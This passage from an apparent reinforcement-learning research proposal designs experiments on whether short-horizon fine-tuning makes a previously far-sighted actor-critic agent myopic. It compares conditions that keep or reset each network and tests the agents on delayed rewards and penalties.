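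Other tasks could supply test states where the horizon is a fixed number of steps. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent with a limited budget stops choosing a risky action somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 steps. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chain of states in which a greedy policy collects small rewards and then a penalty just beyond the horizon. The designer can make the penalty large enough that the choice between greed and patience is very clear.

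The actor and critic need separate networks so that researchers can keep or reset each one independently to find where any far-sightedness survives. Every group starts the second phase with an empty replay buffer.

| Actor | Critic | γ in the second phase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.5 | ordinary fine-tuning |
| kept | reset | 0.5 | effect of the old actor |
| reset | kept | 0.5 | effect of the old critic |
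| reset | reset | 0.5 | training from scratch at the short horizon |
| kept | kept | 0.95 | effect of further training without a change of horizon |

The second phase would use only some combinations of reward and delay, and the test would include the rest, along with unfamiliar layouts. One version of the training data should contain many states where the near-sighted and far-sighted choices differ, and another only states where they agree. A third version could train every group on the same recorded transitions, to separate differences in learning from differences in exploration. The main comparison should not penalize agents for departing from the old policy, though researchers could add that penalty later at several strengths.

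The bricklayer results show that the researchers cannot assume the original agent is far-sighted on the test states, so they would have to confirm this before the second phase. They should also evaluate every agent after fixed amounts of training, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest total reward would favour agents that still wait.

If the groups with an old actor or critic soon make the same choices as the group trained from scratch, in both familiar and unfamiliar states, short-horizon fine-tuning makes this kind of agent myopic. If they match it in the training states but still wait for later rewards in unfamiliar ones, the myopia is limited to the training states. If the gap between the groups keeps shrinking, the old networks are only delaying myopia, so training has to continue until the gap closes or levels off. If agents with the old actor and a new critic stay patient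 while those with a new actor and the old critic do not, the far-sightedness lies in the actor.

The test should also include delayed penalties, because a learned tendency to avoid them corrects itself less readily than a learned willingness to wait for delayed rewards. In the reward task, an agent can take 1 now or wait k steps for 10. In a matching penalty task, it can take 3 now and lose 10 after k steps, or decline and receive 2. The agent's choice should switch at the same discount in both tasks. If fine-tuned agents switch to the immediate 1 at the right discount but still decline the 3, they have adapted to the shorter horizon only for delayed rewards.
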